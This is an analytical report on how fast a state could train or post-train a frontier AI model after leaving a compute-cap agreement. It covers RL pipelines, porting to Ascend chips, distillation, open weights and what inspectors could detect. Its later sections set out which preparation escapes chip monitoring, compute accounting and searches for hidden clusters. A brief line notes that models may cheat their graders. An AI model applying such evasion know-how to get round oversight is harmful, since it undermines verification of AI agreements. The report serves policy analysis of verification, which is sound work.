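Training on bad examples can make a model worse. On a test of turning written problems into mathematical ones, the smaller V4 model scored 63.3 before this training, 62.7 after 10,000 unchecked examples and 58.7 after 50,000. The checked set, which also included short explanations, raised the score to 64.2.

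Preference training usually comes next. People read two answers to the same request and mark the better one, and developers train a scoring model on these choices. If the scoring model gives the two answers scores of a and b, the predicted chance that people prefer the first is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(b − a)), so an answer that scores one point higher has a 73% chance of being preferred. Developers then train the main model to write answers that score highly. Some skip the scoring model and train the main model directly on people's choices.

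In reinforcement learning (RL) on scored tasks, a program, rather than a person, usually grades the result. The task may be solving a maths problem with a known answer or writing code that has to pass tests. An RL environment contains the task, its grader and whatever the model needs to work on it, such as a copy of a software project. This training produces much of a recent model's ability to reason at length and work as an agent.

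Finally, developers evaluate the model on tasks it has not trained on, compare versions, and often go back to an earlier stage to fix a weakness.

### One round of reinforcement learning

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how RL improves as developers add computation. Their basic setup for maths problems works like this:

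1. One group of chips, the generators, takes 48 problems and writes 16 attempts at each, with up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning per attempt.
2. A grader compares each final answer with the known one and gives the attempt 1 or 0.
3. Another group of chips, the trainers, compares each grade with the average for that problem. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so a right attempt is 0.75 above it and a wrong one is 0.25 below. The trainers adjust the weights to make above-average attempts more likely and the rest less likely.
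4. The trainers send the new weights to the generators, which use them for further attempts.

The largest run went through about 7,400 of these updates.

A model learns nothing from a problem that it always or never solves, because every attempt gets the average grade. Khatri and colleagues got better results when they left such problems out of the calculation, and when they permanently dropped any problem that the model solved at least 90% of the time. The tasks therefore have to suit the particular model's ability.

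The team let the generators write continuously and switch to new weights as soon as they arrived, because each group would spend much of its time idle if the generators and trainers took turns. Some tokens therefore come from slightly outdated weights, and the trainers correct for the difference. If the old weights gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the current ones give it 0.6, the token counts 1.2 times as much. A cap on this ratio prevents a few tokens from dominating the update. The trainers also pause if they get more than eight updates ahead of the generators.

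### Why reinforcement learning needs a second port

Writing attempts is inference, the same work as answering a user, and updating the weights is training. The two use different kernels and put different demands on a chip. Inference produces each answer one token at a time and needs fast access to memory, while training processes whole attempts at once and calculates how to change every weight.

Training also needs much more memory than inference. The usual method keeps a 32-bit copy of each weight and two running averages of its past changes, none of which inference needs. At 4 bytes each, these take up 19 terabytes for a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, which would fill the memory of 300 Ascend 910C chips with 64 gigabytes each.

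A state that has ported its pretraining software has only part of what RL requires. It also needs a fast inference program for the same model design, and software that copies the updated weights from the training program to the inference program. At 16 bits per weight, each transfer of a 1.6-trillion-parameter model moves 3.2 terabytes. Tasks in which the model operates a computer also need ordinary processors to run the environments.

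The two programs have to agree closely on the probability of each token, because the trainers' correction depends on it. Khatri and colleagues found that small rounding differences between the inference and training kernels substantially harmed training. When they used 32-bit numbers in the model's last layer, the pass rate their basic method was heading towards rose from 0.52 to 0.61. They used chips from only one maker. A state that generated attempts on Huawei chips and trained on Nvidia ones, or the reverse, could face larger differences.

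Inference is the easier half of the port for a state that relies on Chinese chips, because Chinese developers already use them widely for inference. The state can also test the whole loop early with a smaller model. This would reveal most numerical mismatches, but not the problems of moving terabytes of weights among thousands of chips.

### Post-training DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Ascend chips

On 5 June 2026, the Shenzhen government's social media account announced that a team had completed "full-parameter" post-training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, on Ascend 910C chips. Full-parameter training updates every weight, while methods that need less compute train only a small add-on. 新浪财经's *深圳国产芯片成功训练万亿级AI大模型* (2026), from a Chinese financial news service, carries the statement. It names the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, Harbin Institute of Technology's Shenzhen campus, the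 Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data and Huawei, and concludes that Chinese chips can now train top models.

The cluster had at least 1,000 chips, according to *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026). *国产算力成功完成万亿级AI大模型全参数后训练*, in 证券时报 (Securities Times), reports that the run lasted more than 1,500 steps without interruption. The whole project took a month, and by the end each step took 27 seconds, according to *新突破！国产算力成功完成万亿级大模型全参数训练* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 快科技.

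These early accounts contained few measurements, and Tom's Hardware complained that the claim came without benchmarks or any figure for how efficiently the team had used the chips. The team's paper, *SLAI T-Rex*, supplied both in July. Utilisation rose from 11.67% with the publicly available settings to 34.22%, close to the 35% assumed in this report's examples. V4-Pro could already run on Chinese chips before the project, but one of the main obstacles to training it was the kernel for the backward pass of its attention method. Inference does not use this kernel, which took 17% of computing time. This is good evidence that a lot of work remains after a model can run inference on a new chip.

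The run was far too small to show that Ascend chips can pretrain such a model. DeepSeek used more than 32 trillion tokens for pretraining. If a 910C card has a peak speed of about 700 trillion operations per second, 1,500 steps on 1,000 chips used about 10^22 FLOP. That is roughly a thousandth of the compute estimated for LongCat-2.0, which has the same number of parameters.

The run was also too short to provide much evidence about reliability. At 27 seconds per step, 1,500 steps take 11 hours, or about 11,000 chip-hours. At the failure rate of Meta's Llama 3 run, a cluster of this size would have about an 80% chance of running for 11 hours without interruption. If slower early steps made the run three times longer, the chance would be about 50%.

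The project tested a port of the training software but not the loop between training and inference described above. The Shenzhen government's post described a model that could reflect on its answers and adjust, but the team's paper covers only supervised fine-tuning and continued pretraining (further training on specialist text). Both use the same kind of software as ordinary pretraining. The paper leaves RL with agents to future work.

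A one-month project is still encouraging for a state that wants to prepare. With Huawei's help, supervised post-training of a very large model is now possible at reasonable speed on about 1,000 Ascend chips.

### What can be ready when pretraining ends

The table applies the three tests from the first section to each part of post-training.

| Part | Can a state finish it early? | Does it go out of date? | Can a state test it without the final model? |
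|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | Yes | Slowly | Mostly, on a smaller model |
| Human comparisons of answers | Yes, using other models' answers | Faster, if the new model writes better answers | Partly |
| RL environments and graders | Yes | As models find the tasks too easy | Correctness mostly, difficulty only roughly |
| Software for generating and training | Yes | With each new chip or model design | Yes, but not at full size |
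| Training settings | Partly | With each new model design | Partly |
| Learning by the final model | No | – | No |

Environments are probably the largest item. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. Epoch AI interviewed people in the industry and reported in January 2026 that most tasks cost roughly $200 to $2,000 each. At those prices, 10,000 tasks would cost $2 million to $20 million, which is trivial for a state.

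Time may be a bigger constraint than money. If a specialist needs two days to write and check each task, 200 specialists need about 100 working days to produce 10,000 tasks. They can work in parallel, but a state still has to find and train them. It can reduce the work by using public material. Khatri and colleagues used a public set of about 53,000 maths problems, but public tasks that involve long work in realistic software are harder to find.

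Task difficulty is the main thing a state cannot settle early. It can test its environments on an existing model and remove tasks with broken graders, but it won't know which tasks the future model will find too easy. It could write far more tasks than it needs, at many levels of difficulty, and use the first day of RL to find the useful ones. A stronger model may also find ways to cheat that a weaker one missed, so engineers would have to watch the early attempts and repair graders as they went.

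Human comparisons go out of date faster than tasks because people ideally judge the new model's own answers. If all the comparisons are between answers from an older, weaker model, they give less guidance on choosing between two good answers. A state could collect most of its comparisons early and leave a small final set until the model exists.

The *Financial Times* report on DeepSeek's failed R2 run also said that labelling data for the new model had taken longer than expected. Nobody has published how much of the delay came from labelling, and the chip problems may well have mattered more, but the report is evidence that labelling can delay even a strong company that doesn't finish it early. A state planning a breakout would have a strong incentive to finish it early, and people can label data without any AI chips.

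### How well settings carry over to a larger model

Developers also have to choose settings, such as how much to change the weights at each update, how many attempts to use and how long those attempts can be. They can test these on a small model with little compute, but they need to know whether the best choices stay the same on a large one.

Khatri and colleagues looked for a way to predict the result of a long RL run from its early part. They measured the pass rate on problems held back from training and fitted a curve:

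pass rate = starting rate + (ceiling − starting rate) ÷ (1 + (midpoint ÷ computation)^B)

The midpoint is the amount of computation at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose a model starts at 0.20 and has a ceiling of 0.60, a midpoint of 10,000 GPU-hours and B equal to 1. It reaches 0.40 after 10,000 GPU-hours, 0.52 after 40,000 and 0.56 after 90,000.

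They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on a model with 8 billion parameters, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000. On a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the results up to 45,000. The training recipe they had developed on the smaller model stayed stable on the larger one.

This supports developing a recipe early, but a state would still need runs on the large model, because the curve only predicts the rest of a run that has already started, on the same model and tasks. Khatri and colleagues leave to future work laws that predict across model sizes, as well as RL for agents and for tasks with several turns of interaction. Their largest model is also much smaller than a trillion-parameter model.

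Their experiments show several ways small trials can mislead. Some methods that looked better at a small budget ended up worse at a large one. For example, small batches of problems gave faster early progress but a lower performance ceiling. Some choices became unstable only after 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. Removing the 32-bit fix from their final recipe made little difference on the 8-billion-parameter model but hurt the larger one, so a team that had tested only the smaller model could have dropped the fix as unnecessary.

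Results from outside post-training are also mixed. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that small experiments could predict the best settings for runs with up to 100 times as much computation. Its agents were not language models, and its test environments included Craftax, a survival game. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), which covers scaling laws in general, notes that laws based on models with 100 million parameters or fewer are unreliable. It attributes this to poor tuning, since small models may need a search over hundreds of combinations of settings, and adds that extrapolation magnifies small errors. A state can reduce this problem by practising on an open-weight model with billions of parameters.

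The Shenzhen team's results are a useful test with much larger models. The team developed its method on V4-Flash, the smaller model in the family, and then used it on V4-Pro. The table gives the average score on four planning benchmarks, with four attempts allowed per problem. The V4-Flash averages were calculated from the four separate scores in the paper.

| Model | Before post-training | After supervised fine-tuning | After continued pretraining and supervised fine-tuning |
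|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash | 70.1 | 72.2 | 78.9 |
| V4-Pro | 70.2 | 76.7 | 77.3 |

The full method raised the scores of both models, but the gains came from different stages. Continued pretraining added 6.7 points for V4-Flash and only 0.6 for V4-Pro, where supervised fine-tuning produced nearly all the gain. A team that relied on the small model's results to save time would have used computation on a step that hardly helped the large one. The comparison covers only one narrow subject and does not include a test of continued pretraining by itself on V4-Pro.

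A compute cap would restrict large rehearsals. Khatri and colleagues used Nvidia GB200 chips, which each perform about 2.5×10^15 16-bit operations per second. At 35% utilisation, one of their 16,000-GPU-hour experiments takes about 5×10^22 FLOP, so it would need approval and monitoring under the MIRI draft. The 100,000-GPU-hour run takes about 3×10^23 FLOP, three times the draft's limit for post-training. These figures assume that inspectors would count the computation used to generate the model's attempts as well as to update its weights.

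A state that has begun its breakout can also rehearse post-training while pretraining continues, using a late checkpoint with the same size and design as the final model. Using 5% of the chips for this over the last 30 days would delay the end of pretraining by about a day and a half, but engineers would find many of the faults in the large-scale software and choose most of the settings before the base model was ready.

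### How much compute and time post-training takes

Published figures for post-training compute vary widely. DeepSeek used about 100,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips for the reinforcement learning (RL) of R1-Zero, the first version of its R1 reasoning model. Khatri and colleagues put this at 3.75% of the pretraining compute. At 35% utilisation, it is about 1.2×10^23 FLOP, slightly more than the MIRI draft would allow for post-training. DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1 in *Nature* reports that the RL run for R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 chips and that R1 took another 80 hours, less than 12 days in total.

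Post-training took a larger share of the time for Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, about nine of the 56 days between the start of training and the final evaluation. Post-training includes many short trials and tests, some of which have to run one after another.

More recent models have used far more RL. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase from OpenAI's o1 to o3, and a similar one from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4. xAI's chart at the launch of Grok 4 showed about as much computation for RL as for pretraining. The table applies different RL shares to this report's example of a 165-day pretraining run, assuming the same 100,000 H100e and utilisation.

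| RL computation as a share of pretraining | Extra days |
|---|---|
| 3.75% (R1-Zero) | 6 |
| 10% | 17 |
| 50% | 83 |
| 100% (Grok 4, approximately) | 165 |

A state could have a useful model before the 165 days in the last row are over. Additional computation brings smaller and smaller gains in RL, and the state could use an early version while training continued. In the example curve above, the model makes half its possible gain in the first 10,000 GPU-hours but needs 90,000 to reach 90%. How long post-training takes therefore depends on how good a model the state wants.

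More chips speed up RL only up to a point, because each update needs attempts from fairly recent weights. If a generator writes 50 tokens per second, 12,288 tokens of reasoning take about four minutes, and 7,400 updates done one after another would take 21 days. If eight updates could overlap, the minimum would fall to about 2.6 days, however many chips the state had. With the same overlap, agent tasks that last an hour would take at least 39 days. Larger batches might reduce the number of updates, and faster inference would shorten each attempt, but a state with 500,000 H100e would not finish five times as fast as one with 100,000.

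A state that had prepared its examples, environments and software, and had rehearsed on late copies of the model, could probably finish a modest round of post-training in two to four weeks. Matching the heaviest recent use of RL would take months, mostly because of the computation required and the length of the tasks.

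## Starting from existing weights or from another model's outputs

The schedules so far are for a state that starts with an untrained model, but few would. Most could start with a downloaded open-weight model, and a country with a leading AI company could have a stronger, unreleased one. A state could also collect another model's answers and train on them. The remaining work depends on which of these it has.

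| Starting point | Corpus | Port | Pretraining | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All of it | All of it | The whole run | All of it |
| Downloaded open-weight model | A smaller, specialised one, if the state continues pretraining | Needed for that model's design | Optional | Some or most of it |
| Base model kept from before the cap | None, unless the state continues pretraining | Done, if the state kept the same software and chips | None, or the rest of an interrupted run | All of it |
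| Outputs of a stronger model | Depends on the model that learns from them | Depends on the same model | Depends on the same model | Many worked examples ready, but RL remains |

Downloaded weights do not come with the software needed to train them on a different kind of chip. Cursor, an American company that makes a coding tool, built its Composer 2 model on downloaded weights, but *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes kernels that the company's engineers wrote only for Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips. When the 4-bit kernels used a faster, approximate form of division instead of exact division, training failed after about a hundred RL steps. A state with Ascend chips would have to solve problems like this itself.

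### Continued pretraining

Cursor improved its downloaded model with continued pretraining, the further training on specialist text that the Shenzhen team also tried. It first compared open models on how well they predicted its own code, their programming knowledge and their ability to track changing information. It chose Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, which has 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. Cursor then trained the model to predict the next token in a large, mostly code corpus, at first in passages of 32,000 tokens and later 256,000. Finally, it trained the model briefly on worked coding examples and then used RL on coding tasks.

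Composer 2 scored 61.3 on CursorBench, a test that Cursor built from its own engineers' work, while the original model, Kimi K2.5, scored 36.0. Scores rose less on public tests, from 47.3 to 61.7 on Terminal-Bench and from 65.1 to 73.7 on SWE-bench Multilingual. Both SWE-bench Multilingual scores come from Cursor's own test setup, and Moonshot had reported 73.0 for Kimi K2.5 in a different setup. Some of the improvement therefore comes from fitting the model to Cursor's tool.

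eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that, according to a Cursor executive, only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from its base model. Epoch AI estimates that the base, Kimi K2.5, took 5.8×10^24 FLOP, so Cursor would have added about three times as much, or 1.7×10^25 FLOP. That is 170 times the MIRI draft's limit on post-training, but 100,000 H100e at 35% utilisation could do it in about six days.

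Cursor then trained a second model, Composer 2.5, from the same weights. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports that Cursor used 85% of the model's compute budget for the additional training. If the other 15% is the compute used to train the base model, Cursor added about 3.3×10^25 FLOP, roughly double the amount for Composer 2. The SWE-bench Multilingual score rose by another six points to 79.8.

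Smaller experiments show the advantage of starting from a trained model. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) compares two Portuguese models with about one billion parameters. The one trained from scratch on 120 billion Portuguese tokens scored 11.7, while the one continued from a mainly English model scored 27.1. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) reports training copies of one model, saved at different points in pretraining, on a reasoning task. The copy that had seen 210 billion tokens reached a given level of difficulty with about one-ninth of the computation needed by the copy that had seen 2 billion.

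Continued pretraining can also use scarce text efficiently. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) describes an experiment that continued pretraining a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 4 billion tokens of mathematics. A standard recipe improved average accuracy by 6.34%, and smaller batches with repeated passes added another 5.23%. Combining the answers of eight such models beat a standard run on 73 billion tokens. One pass over the 4 billion tokens takes about 7×10^19 FLOP, far too little to need approval under the MIRI draft.

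The gains shrink as training continues. Cursor's prediction error fell in proportion to the logarithm of the computation, so each equal improvement needed several times as much computation as the one before. Training on specialised text can also make a model forget some of what it learned earlier. *EvoLM* (2025) took a model with one billion parameters, pretrained on 160 billion tokens, and trained it on up to 50 billion more from a narrower subject. Its general scores fell steadily. Mixing in 8 billion tokens of the original data limited the loss, while 1.6 billion or 16 billion worked less well. A state that continues training a downloaded model usually lacks the original corpus, so it would need other general text as a substitute, which public corpora could supply.

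### Post-training a kept base model

A developer can also keep the same base model and repeat or extend its post-training. The Chinese company Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3, which it announced on 14 August 2026, 53 days after its predecessor. Caixin's *Z.AI Pushes AI Model With Coding Edge to Rival Anthropic, Open AI* (2026) reports that the two models share a base and that Z.ai greatly increased the post-training. The table gives scores from Z.ai's own model card, *GLM-5.3*.

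| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Best closed model in Z.ai's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 46.2 | 66.9 | 72.7 |
| Terminal Bench 3.0 (command-line work) | 4.6 | 28.3 | 34.6 |
| CyberGym (finding software flaws) | 77.2 | 84.5 | 83.8 |
| ExploitBench (attacking those flaws) | 24.4 | 54.4 | 78.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (expert questions) | 54.7 | 62.5 | 64.5 |

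Some of these gains are very large for a model with an unchanged base. Z.ai also says that cyber ability developed faster than it expected, which matters because attacks on software are among the abilities that parties to an agreement might most want to prevent. The Interconnects newsletter article *GLM-5.3* attributes the improvement to more RL environments and more compute, and suggests that the model is probably narrower than the best American models. The model card doesn't state how much compute was used, so outsiders cannot tell how much compute each point of improvement took.

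A base model is easy to store. At 16 bits per parameter, the 753 billion parameters of GLM-5.3 take up 1.5 terabytes, which fits on one hard drive. The stored weights preserve a large amount of completed training. *GLM-5* (2026) describes an earlier Z.ai base model that was trained on 27 trillion tokens and then trained further to handle long documents. A state could also store a half-finished model. If a cap stopped the 5×10^26 FLOP example run at its midpoint, a state that kept the weights and the training software's running averages would need 83 more days to finish, instead of 165 to start over.

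Stored weights lose value as methods improve. If training efficiency triples each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a developer could match a three-year-old base model trained with 5×10^26 FLOP using a new run of about 2×10^25 FLOP, which would take 100,000 H100e six days. An agreement that held back research would slow this loss and so make old weights more valuable.

### Distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student needs pretraining first, so a state would usually start with a downloaded model or one of its own. It then takes these steps:

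1. Write or collect questions that cover the abilities it wants.
2. Have the teacher answer them, with its reasoning if possible.
3. Discard answers that a program or another model finds to be wrong.
4. Train the student to reproduce the rest, token by token, as in supervised fine-tuning.

A state that has the teacher's weights can train the student on more information, because it can see the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token. Suppose the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. A text answer shows only the token that was sampled. With the probabilities, the training software can calculate the mismatch across all three tokens, as 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.18, and adjust the student to bring this number towards zero.

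Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) collects the evidence on how much this recovers. The table gives results for DeepSeek-R1 and for smaller Qwen2.5 models trained on its answers, on competition mathematics (AIME), other mathematics (MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

| Model | Active parameters (billions) | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
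| Student, 32B | 32 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student came close to its teacher, but scores fell quickly for students with fewer than 14 billion parameters. Epoch AI estimates that the training takes about 4 billion tokens of data. By the FLOP formula, training the 32-billion-parameter student on that much data takes about 8×10^20 FLOP, a thirteenth of the level above which the MIRI draft requires approval. Sixteen H100e would finish in under two days, so a state could do this part of the work legally and without being noticed.

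Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed for a broad range of abilities severalfold, but probably less than tenfold. Distilled models often do worse on knowledge recall, and developers can tune them too closely to particular tests. Epoch AI also expects developers to need their own large-scale RL, because a model learns to act in many environments partly from its own mistakes. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an investor's essay, argues that distillation cuts the cost of getting from a strong base model to a near-frontier one, while Interconnects doubts that distillation is the main reason Chinese models keep up.

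A more basic limit on distillation in a breakout is that it needs a stronger teacher. Under a cap, the strongest models anyone can query are at or below the permitted level, so their answers could help a state catch up to that level but would do little to take it further. A developer that already had a forbidden model might not offer access to it. A state could collect answers before a breakout, though. Epoch AI says the Chinese company MiniMax may have gathered 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude models, which would fit in 400 gigabytes at 4 bytes each.

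### How far open models trail closed ones

A state with no leading company of its own would start from the best model it could download. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its general index of capabilities. Its October 2025 estimate was three months. Newer estimates for particular abilities are longer, at about seven months for visual reasoning in September 2026 and six to seven months for cyber ability in October, according to Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models*.

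Government testers found similar figures for GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, estimated the gap in cyber ability at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for earlier open models.

These figures probably make open models look closer than they are. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which developers cannot train for, and suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a measured gap of four months could be nearly eight. American companies also tend to test a model for months before releasing it, as Interconnects points out, so their best internal models are further ahead than published comparisons show.

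The lag is also a poor estimate of breakout time. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier* distinguishes how long ago the leaders were at the follower's present level from how long the follower will take to reach the leaders' present level. Epoch AI's estimate of four months measures the first. A follower with a tenth of the chips could need much longer than four months to make the same progress, and one that could copy known methods might need less.

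The lag's effect on a cap depends on where the cap is set. The MIRI draft's training limit is well below the open frontier, since Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 took roughly 4 to 6 times as much computation. A state would do better to download an open model and exceed the draft's post-training limit on it than to train a new model just above the training limit. The example fleet of 100,000 H100e would pass the post-training limit in 48 minutes, although an effort on the scale of Cursor's would take days.

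If the cap were instead near the level of the best closed models, a state relying on open weights would start some months behind it. The state could legally catch up, with inspectors watching, before it left the agreement. Because the leaders would have stopped at the cap, the lag would shrink the longer the agreement lasted. After a few years, most states with enough chips might start from the same level.

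### Whether a breakout still needs a new run

A state that starts from existing weights needs no time to build a corpus or pretrain if the forbidden ability is within reach of more training on a model it holds, and if it has the software to train that model on its own chips. GLM-5.3 is good evidence that a lot is within reach. Epoch AI reports that the model turned published but unshipped Firefox security fixes into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

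Total training computation also predicts ability less well than one might expect. On Epoch AI's index, Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 after about 5.8×10^24 FLOP, while xAI's Grok 4, released six months earlier, scored 147.4 after an estimated 5×10^26. The Grok figure is speculative and the margins of error overlap, but 86 times as much computation did not produce a better score. A FLOP threshold meant to limit ability can therefore forbid one training run and still allow a smaller one that produces a similarly able model.

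The opposing view is that a model well beyond the threshold still needs a large new run, which is true if the base model sets a ceiling that later training cannot raise far enough. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the best performance that developers reach after post-training from a given amount of pretraining, and finds that it rises consistently with pretraining compute, while the raw scores of base models do not. Much of the data comes from a public leaderboard that has since closed, so most of the models probably had far less RL than GLM-5.3. Heavier RL might raise the ceiling.

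Cursor's plans also support the case for a new run. After building two models on the same Kimi weights, the company is training a "significantly larger" one from scratch with ten times the total compute, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*. If the baseline is Composer 2.5's total compute, the new run would use about 4×10^26 FLOP, close to the example run.

The limited supply of training data helps explain why a developer would train a new model from scratch. A state would need 2,600 trillion tokens to use 5×10^26 FLOP on continued pretraining of Kimi K2.5, which has 32 billion active parameters. That is 280 passes through the whole Olmo 3 pool, and repetition stops helping much after about four passes. The state would have to use most of the computation for RL or a larger model, and a larger model generally needs its own pretraining.

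The argument for starting from existing weights is therefore strongest when the cap is near or below the open frontier, and for abilities such as coding and hacking, where programs can score the results. The argument for a new run is stronger for a model clearly better than any that exists, unless the state has kept a large enough base model from before the cap. Today's open weights cannot serve as that base. States with leading AI companies, above all the United States, are the most likely to have one. A state that had stored a 5×10^26 FLOP base and had its post-training ready would save all 165 days of the example run, leaving only the weeks of post-training.

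## What preparation an agreement can observe or limit

Besides limiting chips, an agreement could lengthen breakout time by forbidding some of the preparation, or by letting inspectors notice it early enough to act. The MIRI draft, the most detailed text to check this against, counts "precursor steps" towards superintelligence as dangerous activities. But it counts only those covered by its articles on training, chips and research, which leave out most of what a state would do to prepare.

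| Preparation | Does the MIRI draft forbid it? | Would chip monitoring show it? | Does permitted work produce it anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering a corpus with known methods | No | Hardly, since it needs few AI chips | Yes |
| Rewriting web text with an existing model | No, because this is inference | Only as ordinary inference | Yes |
| Writing and testing kernels | No | Only as small jobs | Yes |
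| Building RL environments and worked examples | No | No | Yes, for coding tools and similar products |
| Trial post-training of an older model | Above 10^23 FLOP | Yes, if the trial is large | Partly |
| Shakedown run on the whole fleet | Above 10^24 FLOP | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Keeping a base model from before the cap | No | No | Yes |

Permitted work can include much of the data preparation for a breakout. By the FLOP formula, a model with 4.7 billion active parameters, as many as China Telecom's TeleChat3-105B, could train on 35 trillion tokens using 9.9×10^23 FLOP, just under the draft's limit. A company could therefore build a corpus as large as those used for recent Chinese frontier models while developing a lawful product, and an inspector who found the corpus would have no breach to report.

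Inspectors can also best judge how ready a state is by observing its permitted training. Before any run above 10^22 FLOP, the draft by Scher and colleagues requires the developer to show inspectors all the training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then approve the run in writing. They would see whether the port works and how good the corpus is. However, the requirement covers only what the run uses, so the developer would not have to disclose text or RL environments kept for later.

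These runs may use only methods on an approved list. The draft defines methods broadly, including filtering data, generating data, splitting text into tokens, dividing a model among chips and reinforcement learning. A state could therefore prepare freely with the methods of 2025 but could not test new ones in an approved run. This would limit how good its preparation could become but would not stop it from preparing.

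### What chip monitoring can show

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking that declared uses of AI chips are what the operator claims and that there are no undeclared uses, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. It considers only activities that use thousands of chips for several months, so that monitoring does not intrude on smaller work. An eight-hour rehearsal on 100,000 H100e uses much less compute than that. It takes 800,000 chip-hours, about a ninth of what 5,000 chips provide in two months.

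The main method for known data centres is compute accounting, which Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe as follows:

1. The operator keeps a register of what its chips have done.
2. Inspectors check the register, for example by re-running part of a declared job in a data centre that both sides trust.
3. The operator shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a prohibited run.

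The accuracy inspectors need depends on what they want to rule out. A fleet of 100,000 H100e provides 72 million chip-hours in 30 days. At 35% utilisation, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 800,000 of them, so inspectors can rule one out by accounting for all but 1.1% of the month's use. To rule out an undeclared trial of 10^22 FLOP, they would have to account for all but 0.011%. Compute accounting is therefore much better at finding the forbidden run than at finding the trials that come before it.

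Monitors that record the programs on the chips could reveal more. Baker and colleagues describe both security features inside the chips and devices that record the traffic between chips, including kernels. Finding fast backward-pass kernels, which only training needs, would show that a state had at least part of a working port. But a permitted training run would leave the same evidence, and much of the monitoring technology still needs development.

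Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting how much data can pass between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to one another and only a slow link to the rest of the data centre. The slow link could carry the text that inference produces but not the updates that chips exchange during training. They think operators could do this with small changes to existing equipment and without showing inspectors any code.

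Engineers could still tune kernels within a group of 128 chips, as Huawei's team did with PanGu-α, but they could not rehearse on thousands. A state that broke out would have to replace the links before it could train across the fleet. It could not start that work until it left the agreement, and inspectors at the site would probably see it. The limit therefore adds to breakout time work that the state could otherwise have done beforehand.

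Hidden clusters are harder to check. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that as violations require less computation, the search for them is the first part of verification to fail. Satellites reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100e, but may miss smaller ones. The paper cites Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner but has identified the facilities for only 15% of them. A search for hidden clusters could find a site for training a frontier model, but would be unlikely to find a team testing kernels.

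MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) extends the draft's definition of a cluster that needs monitoring to include any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount on 16 H100s. The aim is to stop a state from training across many small, unregistered sites. MIRI estimates that the change would nearly double the cost of such a network and require five times as many sites. The change would barely affect filtering or kernel work, which need neither that much memory nor a network of sites.

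### Research restrictions and the people who do the work

The MIRI draft also restricts research, monitoring some kinds and banning others. These restrictions cover new training methods that would greatly increase general ability or greatly reduce the computation needed, training spread across unmonitored sites, and the design of more efficient AI chips. The draft does not restrict applied work such as medical diagnosis.

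Repeating a published recipe is probably not research in this sense, but improving it might be. A regulator could reasonably restrict work like Nvidia's on Nemotron-CC, which improved the selection of web text, while allowing anyone to run the finished filters. It is less clear whether tuning a port counts as research. A faster kernel does not reduce the FLOP a model needs, but the draft counts a new way of dividing a model among chips as a training method.

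Enforcement would depend on monitoring the people who do the research. Scher and colleagues propose interviewing researchers, tracking where former frontier researchers work, and placing auditors in organisations that do work close to the restricted kind. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. They also cite David Luan, who led Amazon's AI research lab and said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large training budget.

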